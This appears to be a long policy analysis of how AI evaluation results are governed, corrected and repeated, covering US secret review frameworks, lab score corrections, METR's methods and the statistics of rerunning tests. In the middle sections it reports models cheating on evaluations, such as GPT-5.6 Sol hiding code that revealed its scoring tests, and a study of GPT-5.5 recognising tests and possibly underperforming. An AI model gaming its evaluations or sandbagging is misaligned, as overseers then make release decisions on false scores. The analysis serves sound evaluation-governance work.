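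Reporters have learned a few of the framework's terms. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework specifies that it does not restrict open models, which anyone can download, once they are released. A source told Axios that the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Neither side has to release results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman called the government's review of Astra productive, but only OpenAI's judgement of Astra is public.

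*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, listed what was still unknown about the framework, including which models it covers, who can see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold them all. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the government refused despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

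*White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reviews the list in which the government had to describe each record it withheld. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records, mostly emails, are notices to AI companies about which partners may use a covered model before release. They run from 25 June, the day before the limited launch of GPT-5.6, to 17 September, although the list does not name the models. The government cited only one record for the framework's legal authority, a draft executive order from May. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government may withhold any of the records.

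The administration has since added a safety agreement, which AI companies signed with Trump in late September and which he called morally binding. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report from 4 December, the companies are to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee, which will judge whether they have kept the agreement, is due to meet by 31 January 2027. The agreement relies on the companies to police themselves, and the administration has not explained how it fits with the secret framework.

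### Holding back a report without changing a score

There is no sign that an official changed a test result in any of these episodes. The export controls determined who could use two models, but Anthropic's published scores for them did not change. The government influenced GPT-5.6's release date and first customers. The NSA director can determine that a model is covered, but that doesn't change the results in any system card.

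The government used its power over its own results in June, when officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the agencies carried out the new order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter, who said CAISI was still testing models internally. The White House had also made CAISI take down its May announcement of the three new agreements.

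An official could mislead the public by stopping CAISI from publishing a result, without revising or withdrawing it. Suppose CAISI used a bigger token budget than the outside evaluator and scored the invented model at 70. Neither result is wrong, but if CAISI may not publish, the public sees only the outside evaluator's 52 and concludes that the model barely crossed the threshold.

The halt was supposed to last until the agencies had implemented the order. That work ended in August, but the Associated Press found in November that the unit, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had not resumed publishing. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

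Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the unit's findings to suit the industry. There is evidence of muting, but the story gives no example of an altered score. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs.

Some of its work still reaches the public through a partner. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, which it developed with CAISSI. Scale ran about 30 leading models on it and reported that the best got roughly 67% right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. These results are useful for comparing models, but they do not replace the government's own judgement of a model before its release.

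### The British alternative

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models, sometimes before release, and publishes many of its findings. It cannot block a release or force a developer to hand over a model.

The institute's influence comes from what it publishes. If it scored the hypothetical model at 70, it could report that figure and the token budget, subject to any confidentiality terms it had accepted. The developer would then have to explain to customers and reporters why its own system card listed a score of 52. The developer could still launch on schedule and could decline to provide its next model.

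People the institute never planned for can also use its published results. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's briefing for the US Congress on the dispute between the administration and Anthropic, cited the institute's December 2025 report on trends in frontier AI as evidence of the models' limitations. Congress was by then asking why America's own testing unit had stopped publishing.

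One government's discretion can interfere with another's tests. The June directive barred all foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos, which as written would have included foreign nationals at the British institute. Conner lists as an open question whether the secret framework also restricts sharing with other governments. If it does, the institute could lose access to unreleased American models, and the public would then lose one of the few official testers that still publish.

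### Certification and discretion side by side

Under both the EU's certificates and the American reviews, an outside body checks a system before it reaches customers. The table compares US practice in 2026 with the AI Act's rules for systems that need a notified body.

| | Mandatory certification (EU) | Discretionary review (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The system belongs to a category listed in law | A developer volunteers a model, or officials decide to step in |
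| Standard | Public requirements, with official standards still to come | Classified hacking tests and an unpublished framework; no published standard for the export controls |
| Decider | A notified body | The NSA director decides whether a model is covered; Commerce imposed the export controls |
| Deadline | No fixed date for the first decision; certificates expire after four or five years | Early access lasts up to 30 days; the order sets no date for a decision |
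| Reasons | The body must explain a refusal or withdrawal | The order requires none |
| Appeal | The Act guarantees one | None under the order; a developer can try to sue under other laws |
| Publication | The requirements are public, but the test file usually is not | Neither side has to publish anything |

The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) similarly contrasts the classified American tests with the AI Act's public criteria for sorting systems by risk. Certification is weaker on deadlines and publication, because a notified body can take months and the public will rarely see the tests behind a certificate.

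Lawyers call an official's obligation a *ministerial duty* if it leaves the official no choice once certain conditions are met. For example, a clerk must issue a marriage licence to any couple who are old enough, are unmarried and have paid the fee, even if the clerk thinks the marriage is a terrible idea. If the clerk refuses, a court can order them to issue the licence. When an official has a discretionary power, a court can usually check only whether they stayed within the law and acted reasonably, and it will not normally make the choice itself.

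A notified body has no discretion over part of its duty. Once it finds that a system meets the requirements, it must issue the certificate. It cannot refuse because the company's chief executive criticised a minister, or because it wants a rival to launch first.

But the finding itself requires judgement. In the stadium example, the Act sets no numerical limit for deciding whether the update's higher false-alarm rate for older women is acceptable, so two honest certifiers could disagree. The law could remove that freedom only by setting exact limits, which would bring back the problem of outdated tests.

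In practice, others can check more of a certifier's decision than of the one Commerce made in June 2026. Commerce chose both the question and the answer, whereas a certifier answers a question set by law and gives written reasons that an appeal body can check against the file.

### The dispute over the American record

Critics from across the political spectrum think the US now has a de facto licensing system. On the day of the limited GPT-5.6 launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that events had confirmed its earlier reading of the order as an involuntary approval regime. The Center for American Progress, on the left, reached the same conclusion in August. Its main evidence was that the government punished one developer and another then complied with a request.

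That sequence suggests that the government pressured OpenAI, though the company might have agreed to a short delay anyway, since it has its own reasons to release dangerous models in stages. Emil Michael, a leader of the administration's new AI task force, has since made the threat fairly explicit. He has said that the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. His statement makes it hard to describe taking part as voluntary.

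Cato, a libertarian think tank, objects that there is no threshold for deciding when a company has broken its side of the bargain, and that the executive does not have to publish its reasoning. It also worries that officials who can delay a model over hacking could restrict speech by delaying another for being "too woke" and giving hacking as the reason. American courts are generally suspicious of systems that require permission before speaking, and when they allow one, they tend to demand clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge. The 2026 reviews were fairly quick, but they did not have clear standards or access to a judge in any public form.

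Officials could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, and nobody outside would know, according to the Center for American Progress. The Center offers no evidence that this has happened. But Anthropic was already in court with the administration over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk when the export controls arrived. Even if officials acted only out of concern about the jailbreak, they had published nothing that would prove it.

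RANE, a risk-analysis firm, raises a different objection, warning that limits on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese rivals. The delays so far have been short, at 18 days for Anthropic and 12 for OpenAI, and both companies have released stronger models since. Uncertainty may do more harm than the delays, because developers cannot plan around a standard they have not seen.

Defenders of the reviews can cite the same short delays. The government moved quickly on a possible danger, allowed the models to return once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, and did not seek a permanent veto. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

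Supporters of this view can also defend the secrecy. In its reply to Protect Democracy, the government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and that the names of trusted partners come from companies' confidential customer lists. An attacker would like to know which banks and power companies are using a new model to look for holes in their software, and which are not.

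This is a good reason to withhold the names and the test tasks, but a much weaker one to withhold the whole framework. Protect Democracy, which has a stake in the outcome, points out that the June order called for classified tests but not for a classified framework, and that the companies have already seen the text. Without revealing any hacking tasks, the government could publish who decides, how long they may take and how a developer can object.

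Officials can also act quickly without keeping their decisions secret afterwards. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, review by the courts and possibly an override by Congress. Under such a law, an official could still give a developer 90 minutes to act on a jailbreak, but would then have to give reasons to people who could reverse the decision.

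## Who finds errors in published results and who corrects them

Developers want control over results because they know their models best, and evaluators want it because they know their tests. Both arguments depend on the party in charge noticing mistakes. By late 2026, developers and evaluators had published enough corrections to check whether it does. In nearly every case where the finder is known, the organisation that ran the test, whether a developer or an outsider, found the error itself.

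The corrections were very different, though. Fixing a mistyped score is clerical, deciding that a model cheated is a judgement about scoring, and replacing the tasks produces a different test. Giving all these decisions to the same person makes little sense.

### Clerical corrections

A clerical correction changes a document to match a record that was already right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 first reported a score of 70.7% on MMMU-Pro, a test with questions that combine text and images. On 10 February Anthropic changed this to 70.6% and described the change as a fix to the reported score, so the first figure was probably a copying or rounding error.

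Whoever published the document should correct it once someone shows that it differs from the record. This is close to a ministerial duty, because the publisher has nothing left to decide.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 described one test as having a limit of one million tokens. Six days after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected this to an unlimited token budget. The score stayed the same, but a reader who relied on the original description might have expected the model to do better with more tokens. Since an evaluation result includes the test conditions as well as the score, this correction was a revision of the result.

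Sometimes a developer needs to correct its summary of another organisation's findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview summarised findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies the welfare of AI systems. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected the summary to match the latest version of Eleos' report. Although Eleos controlled its own findings, most people would read about them in the summary, which Anthropic controlled.

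### A mistake in METR's calculations

METR cannot measure a model's time horizon directly. It gives the model about 230 tasks, usually several times each, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a skilled human needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

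Until 3 March 2026, METR's software also penalised high values of β, which made the curves flatter than the data justified. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks. If β is 2, its chance of success falls to 50% at eight hours, but if β is 1, that happens only at 16 hours. The actual penalty had a much smaller effect, but in the same direction for the strongest models. METR (2026) said removing it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The forum user tdko wrote that Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 14.5 hours to 12.

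This mistake had a correct fix, and METR could make it without rerunning any model. Outsiders could check the fix because METR publishes its analysis code and data.

METR then showed that a judgment call could change a result even more than a mistake. About 15% of its tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Leaving them out cuts Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, from almost 12 hours to just over seven. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks, and METR kept them in. METR suspected the gap came from a few tasks that happened to suit the model.

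An evaluator could defend either figure. If the developer were allowed to choose, it could pick seven hours when it wanted the model to look safe and 12 hours when it wanted to appear ahead of its rivals.

### OpenAI's changes to Astra's results

On 22 September, 19 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, its set of tests on medical questions. According to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the reason was "a misconfiguration in the previous evaluations". Astra's score on HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians' work, is now 64.7. The log entry does not give the old scores, but OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed 63.4, which was probably the score before the correction. If so, Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from 2.9 points to 4.2.

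Readers can check the length deduction in the new score of 64.7. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, to stop models from gaining points by being long-winded. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowers its score from 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI did not explain what it had misconfigured, so readers cannot check the part that went wrong.

That explanation would also show whether the wrong setting affected only the grading or how the model worked. OpenAI could regrade the old answers if only the grading was affected, but otherwise it needed new ones. Repeating the test gives a developer the chance to keep whichever score it prefers.

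The launch post changed more often. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post and found several changes besides the shifting hallucination rate. On OpenAI's own version of ExploitBench, the score for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI then said the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy, and by 5 September the post showed 5.5% again.

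Some of the changes affected a rival's score. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the post first gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8%. The figure fell to 78%, rose to 83%, and was back at 87.8% by 5 September. While the lower figures were posted, Astra's lead looked bigger than in the first version.

The view that the developer should decide doesn't clearly settle a case like this, because one developer was publishing a score for another's model. Anthropic knows Fable best, but only OpenAI could edit the post. OpenAI usually takes such scores from public leaderboards, in which case checking the leaderboard should settle which number is right. But OpenAI tested the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, so Anthropic would have to persuade OpenAI, a competitor, that OpenAI had made a mistake.

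Much of this may have an innocent explanation. Different research teams at OpenAI calculate the scores and send them to a central team for publication, so someone could easily have mixed up two sets of test conditions late in the process. But researchers at Stanford told Forlini that companies also re-run tests under different conditions to get better numbers, and it is impossible to tell from the archived copies alone which happened here.

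### Deciding whether a model cheated

To estimate a time horizon, METR runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Software and staff flag runs in which the model may have cheated. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide their scores, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

This review lowered GPT-5.4's estimate from a first-pass figure of about 13 hours to about six. METR added GPT-5.4 to its public list on 10 April 2026, after the model's release.

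GPT-5.6 Sol gave METR a much bigger problem. It cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) published the estimates that followed from three ways of treating such attempts:

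| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out is the least useful option here, because it removes all the data on several of the longest tasks.

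METR judged that Sol was not Critical for AI self-improvement under OpenAI's framework. The choice of estimate did not determine this judgment, which relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities.

OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said it had not changed any conclusions in response to this review, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

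Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 first reported a score of 74.72% on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online. After release, Anthropic improved its software for detecting cheating and found nine more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. On 6 March it marked all nine as wrong, which lowered the score to 74.01%.

Anthropic could have rerun the test instead, and the model might have solved some of the nine honestly. Marking them wrong was quicker and gave Anthropic no chance to improve its score. But Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring of the single-agent setups, so the scores for the others may still include some cheating.

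Counting cheating as failure is cautious when a company is advertising a model, since it makes the model look weaker. On a test for dangerous abilities, it can make the model look safer than it is. In the invented hacking test, removing the four copied answers takes the model below its threshold. But a model that breaks into the scoring system to get the answer has shown some of the skill that a hacking test is supposed to measure.

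The evaluator should therefore write its rule on cheating before it sees the scores, and people with no stake in the release should apply the rule. They will still get some cases wrong, partly because task wording can affect how often a model cheats. When the treatment of cheating matters as much as it did for Sol, the evaluator should publish all the estimates so that whoever makes the determination can explain which one they relied on.

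### Repairing or replacing the test

In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of the test behind its estimates. METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and updated 53, together 40% of the set, usually because of confusing instructions, scoring errors, or easy ways to cheat. METR had been publishing results based on the original set since March 2025.

METR also added 73 tasks and moved to Inspect, testing software made by Britain's AI Security Institute. It then produced new estimates for 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. Some changed a lot:

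| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |

The new test mostly lowered older models' time horizons and raised those of newer models, which also made AI progress look faster. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the new test, compared with 165 days on the old one.

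METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software to measure the software's effect. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes on the old software and 270 on the new. METR concluded that most of the changes in its estimates came from the new set of tasks and from random variation between runs. The comparison does not separate the effect of repairing bad tasks from that of adding new ones, so it does not show how wrong the old GPT-5 estimate was.

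METR's old estimate for GPT-5 was still accurate as a description of how the model did on the old test. METR kept both sets of estimates public, so readers can compare models on the same version of the test. It could not produce new estimates for some older models because they were no longer publicly available. If an evaluator finds a serious fault in a test after a developer has retired the model, the evaluator can withdraw the old result but may be unable to replace it.

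OpenAI did something similar with some of Astra's alignment tests. On 22 September it noted in the main text that it had updated the tests, and it put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. It had been less careful on 9 September, when it revised a section on whether Astra reasons about how its work will be graded and removed a chart comparing models "to reduce confusion". Readers now need an old copy of the card to see that chart.

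The organisation that maintains a test is the natural one to decide which tasks belong in it, but it should not be able to change the meaning of a safety threshold by accident. Suppose the maintainer of the invented hacking test replaced 20 easy tasks with 20 very hard ones, and the model's score fell from 52 to 40. The model would be just as dangerous as before, but its score would now be below the developer's threshold of 50. Whoever set that threshold has to decide whether it still makes sense for the new test.

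### How the developers' and evaluators' claims hold up

The main corrections compare as follows:

| Result | Change | Fault or reason | Who found it | Who changed the record | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, MMMU-Pro | 70.7% to 70.6% | Misreported score | Not stated | Anthropic | Days after release |
| Opus 4.6, time horizon | 14.5 to 12 hours | Mistake in fitting the curve | METR | METR | After release |
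| Astra, HealthBench Professional | Probably 63.4 to 64.7 | Misconfigured test | Not stated | OpenAI | 19 days after release |
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% to 2%, then back | Not fully explained | Fortune noticed the changes | OpenAI | From launch day |
| GPT-5.4, time horizon | About 13 to about 6 hours | Cheating | METR's reviewers | METR | Published after release |
| Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp | 74.72% to 74.01% | Cheating that the first check missed | Anthropic | Anthropic | 17 days after release |
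| GPT-5, time horizon | 138 to 214 minutes | New and repaired tasks, new software | METR | METR | Months after release |

These cases give some support to the view that whoever ran the test should control its result. METR and Anthropic each caught cheating in their own tests, and METR found its own modelling mistake. In the cases that were fully explained, whoever found the error needed the transcripts or the scoring method. Knowing how the developer had trained the model does not seem to have helped much.

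That weakens developers' claim to authority over an outsider's results, but it supports their authority over tests they run themselves. It also gives little reason to expect evaluators to be quick. METR used its faulty tasks for up to ten months, longer than Anthropic or OpenAI took to make any of the corrections above.

A bigger problem for both is that every change in the table became public on or after release day. If a release decision had depended on any of these scores, the people making it might have used the wrong one. Developers and evaluators probably catch many other errors before release, but these rarely become public.

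None of the developers' corrected scores in the table came from a test for a capability threshold. Anthropic's score on a web-browsing test fell by less than a point, and OpenAI's score on a medical test probably rose slightly. It is much easier to be honest about changes like these than about one that would stop a launch, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would do if a correction put a model over the threshold for biological weapons.

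Fortune, the only outsider in the table, noticed that a number had changed, but its reporter had to ask OpenAI which version was right.

### What a correction record should contain

Laboratories that test things like drinking water have long had rules for correcting reports. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, which accreditation bodies use to judge whether a laboratory is competent, a laboratory that changes a report after issuing it must clearly identify the change and, where appropriate, give the reason. It must make the change in a further document marked as an amendment to the original. If it issues a whole new report, that report needs its own identifier and a reference to the one it replaces.

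The standard also requires the laboratory to keep both the original and the amended data in its internal records, along with the date of the change, what changed, and who was responsible. When the laboratory discovers that it did some work incorrectly, it has to consider the effect on earlier results and, where necessary, notify the customer.

An AI evaluator could adopt nearly all of this. For the four copied answers in the invented hacking test, the record might look like this:

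| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Old value | 52 of 100 tasks |
| New value | 48 of 100 tasks |
| Reason | The model copied four answers from a file left in the test environment |
| Date | 3 June, two days before the planned release |
| Author | The evaluator's lead reviewer, with a second reviewer's agreement |
| Effect on the determination | The score is now below the line of 50; the developer's committee has been told and will reconsider |

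The last entry matters more for AI models than for most laboratory work because one changed score can affect a release. It should appear even if there was no effect. The developer has to supply it, since an outside evaluator may not know how the committee used the score.

Anthropic's entry for Sonnet 4.6 comes fairly close to this. It includes both scores, the date, the number of answers affected and the reason for the change. It also discloses that Anthropic did not repeat the test, but does not explain why, and it does not name the person responsible. OpenAI's entry on HealthBench includes the date and a very brief reason, but readers have to find the new scores in the table below and the old ones elsewhere.

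OpenAI had asked more of others four months earlier, when it advised evaluators who remove successes obtained by cheating to show which ones they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement. There is no obvious reason to hold a developer's corrections to a lower standard.

Other commitments are even looser. SecureBio promises to publish errata but does not specify what an erratum must include. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) includes a notice that Google may update its model cards from time to time, for instance with new evaluations as a model improves. The notice does not commit Google to keeping the old scores or listing what it changed. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that the industry should have a norm of reporting what is different about a test whenever a company revises a score.

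### Errors that nobody disclosed

Published corrections are a poor guide to the number of errors. Suppose two developers each publish ten wrong scores. One finds eight and lists every correction, while the other never looks. The first will appear in articles about unreliable testing, and the second will seem to have a perfect record. If customers and journalists treat a long list of corrections as a sign of carelessness, developers will have a reason to publish fewer corrections.

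Changes between documents are also hard to interpret. OpenAI warns in Astra's system card that the scores it lists there for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch. A reader who finds two different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore cannot assume that either is wrong, and could mistake a real error for an ordinary update.

An insider revealed at least one serious case. In 2025 Meta denied that it had inflated its Llama 4 model's scores by testing an internal version instead of the release version. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, as Forlini recounts.

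## When a test may be run again before release

Before release, a corrected score or repeated test can still change the decision to launch. A workable rule has to allow corrections without letting a developer repeat a test until it gets the result it wants.

### Good reasons to repeat a test

The simplest reason to run a test again is that the first run was broken. If six tasks in the invented hacking test were missing a file, the evaluator can restore the file and rerun those six. Rerunning all 100 could also change the results of the other 94, which didn't need to be rerun.

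The fault can also lie outside the test. A company that hosts a model may serve a degraded copy, for instance by compressing the model too much or configuring it wrongly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap. An unreleased model has no published scores, so an outside evaluator would have to ask the developer for its internal ones.

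A changed model also needs a new test, because the old score describes the old snapshot. For certified products in the EU, the rules on substantial modification determine when a change is big enough to require a new test, and for most other models the developer decides.

A tester may find a better way to draw out what the model can do. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's long hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which keeps relevant details available to the model as the work gets longer. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a failure of measurement, so a low score from the weaker harness would be a poor reason to clear the model.

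Finally, new evidence can cast doubt on a score. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would do badly on purpose if a high score might block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised it was being tested. If a model that often recognised tests got a low score for hacking, an evaluator would have good reason to disguise the test better and run it again.

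All these reasons apply whatever the score was. A tester who would not have repeated the run after the opposite result probably has no good reason to repeat it.

### The triggers at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

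- a frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
- a system that acts on its own over many steps and is substantially more capable than earlier ones, even if only staff will use it
- a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as letting customers train it further, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply
- an incremental update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, with an unexpectedly large gain in ability

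OpenAI may have to retest an unchanged model if customers can train it on their own data, because some of them may bring out abilities that the original test missed. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

The last example is slightly circular, since the company may need a test to discover that an update has made an unexpected leap. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework partly addresses this by providing for lighter tests when the company releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed, though OpenAI writes only that it "may" run them.

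Under the same framework, OpenAI can skip the six-monthly update of a Model Report if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The exception for an upcoming release avoids some pointless paperwork, but if the launch is delayed, the old report could stay in use for longer than intended.

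Anthropic's rule on off-cycle updates requires the company to publish a risk analysis in two situations. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model used inside the company could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all the models it has analysed. In the second situation, it has 30 days from that determination to publish the analysis.

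Comparing a new model with the ones already analysed is sensible. If Anthropic released three slightly better models in a row without analysing any of them, it would have to compare the third with the last model it did analyse, so a large total change could not go unnoticed just because each step was small. The 30-day limit is weaker because it starts when the company makes its own determination, not when the evidence arrives. The rule also requires an analysis but does not expressly require a new test, so Anthropic could sometimes write the analysis from results it already has.

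Neither company's triggers limit how often a developer may repeat a test that it was not required to repeat.

### How repetition can change the answer

Suppose a different invented model truly solves 55% of all hacking tasks of a certain kind, and the danger line is 50%. An evaluator draws 100 new tasks for each run. The number of tasks solved, X, then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of a score below 50 is

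P(X ≤ 49) = Σ C(100, i) × 0.55^i × 0.45^(100−i), summed from i = 0 to 49, ≈ 0.1346

About 13% of runs therefore put the model on the safe side of the line, where it does not belong. If the developer runs the test k times and reports only the lowest score, the reported score will be 50 or higher only if every run is. The chance of a falsely reassuring score is

1 − (1 − 0.1346)^k

That comes to about 35% for three runs and 51% for five. With five runs, the developer is more likely than not to get at least one score that makes the model look safe, although the model has not changed.

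This can happen even if everyone involved is honest and thinks they are being careful. Suppose the developer's policy is to double-check alarming scores. If the first score is 50 or more, the team runs the test once more and uses the second score. If the first score is below 50, the team sees no need to check it. This policy raises the chance of clearing the model from 13% to 25%.

The calculation changes if each run uses the same tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two sources of chance. Prediction noise is the variation in a model's answers to the same question, which a tester can measure by asking again. Data noise comes from which questions happened to be in the test, so repeating them cannot reduce it. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which estimates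 performance across the broader population of similar questions.

Suppose the model always solves 43% of all such tasks, never solves 33%, and solves the other 24% half the time. It still solves 55% overall. If the evaluator's 100 tasks match those proportions exactly, each score is 43 plus the number of heads in 24 coin tosses. The score falls below 50 only if there are six heads or fewer, which happens about 1% of the time.

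But the evaluator might have drawn a harder set, with 38 tasks that the model always solves, 38 that it never solves and 24 that it solves half the time. The average score on that set is 50, and 42% of runs fall below the line. About one set in seven would average 50 or lower.

| Tasks used | One run below 50 | Lowest of three below 50 | Lowest of five below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks for each run | 13% | 35% | 51% |
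| One typical set, reused | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| One hard set, reused | 42% | 80% | 93% |
| One set, reused, averaged over all possible sets | 13% | 23% | 28% |

Reusing the tasks gives a developer less room to fish for a low score on average, because the runs share the luck of the draw. It also means that repeats can make a misleading set look reliable. Five runs on the hard set would give scores close to 50, and their close agreement would not reveal that the model's true rate is 55%. (The earlier figures of 15% for one run and 39% for three also assumed a fixed set of tasks.)

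Whether the evaluator should reuse the same tasks or use new ones depends on why it is repeating the test. To find out whether a last round of training changed the model, it should give the same tasks to the snapshots from before and after that training. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* shows that such paired comparisons can sometimes detect differences several times smaller than unpaired comparisons can. To find out whether the model can do more than half of all tasks of that kind, the evaluator needs new ones.

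### How much scores vary in practice

A model's score can change by several percentage points when the same test is run again. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. They used two harnesses and two levels of randomness, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. The gap between the best and worst runs of a combination ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness.

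The attempts usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one case, a model's two attempts began with the same 93 tokens. In the first, the model then wrote that it would "search" for a piece of code, looked in a single file, and put the repair in the wrong place. In the second, it wrote that it would "check" the source code, searched a whole folder, and fixed the bug.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between runs, an evaluator needs about nine runs of each system to reliably detect a two-point improvement and about 36 to detect a one-point improvement. The typical standard deviation they found was 1.5 points on 500 tasks, and it would be about 3.4 points on 100 similar tasks. The models they tested were much weaker than the best current ones, and a model that solves nearly every task has less room to vary. But a model near a danger line set at half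 the tasks still has plenty of room to vary.

An overall score can barely change between runs even when individual results do. *AgentLens* (2026) tested one setup of the model GLM-5.1 five times on the same coding scenarios. The overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, but results on 16 of the 32 test points varied between runs. The model passed 15 of the others every time and failed one every time.

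A model's score on a single task can change greatly between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) has models carry out office work in real business software and resets the software to the same state before each run. On one expense claim, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A company choosing a model to process expenses should worry about the failures. If the task were breaking into a bank, the good run would matter more, because it shows that the model can do most of the job.

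### Low scores for danger, high scores for sales

A developer benefits from a score that is too low on a test for a dangerous ability, because it can avoid extra safeguards or a delay, and from one that is too high on a commercial leaderboard, because it brings customers. Always using the highest score from repeated runs would therefore be cautious on a hacking test but would reward cherry-picking on a leaderboard.

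The best-documented case of choosing among repeated tests is a commercial one, involving Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena). Visitors to the site vote on pairs of anonymous answers. Arena converts the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could privately test several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score of the one they chose. It counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4, or 43 including the site's image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and the academic labs had none.

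Each score contains some luck, so the highest of several will tend to be too high. In the paper's notation, if β̂ₖ is the estimated strength of version k, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ]

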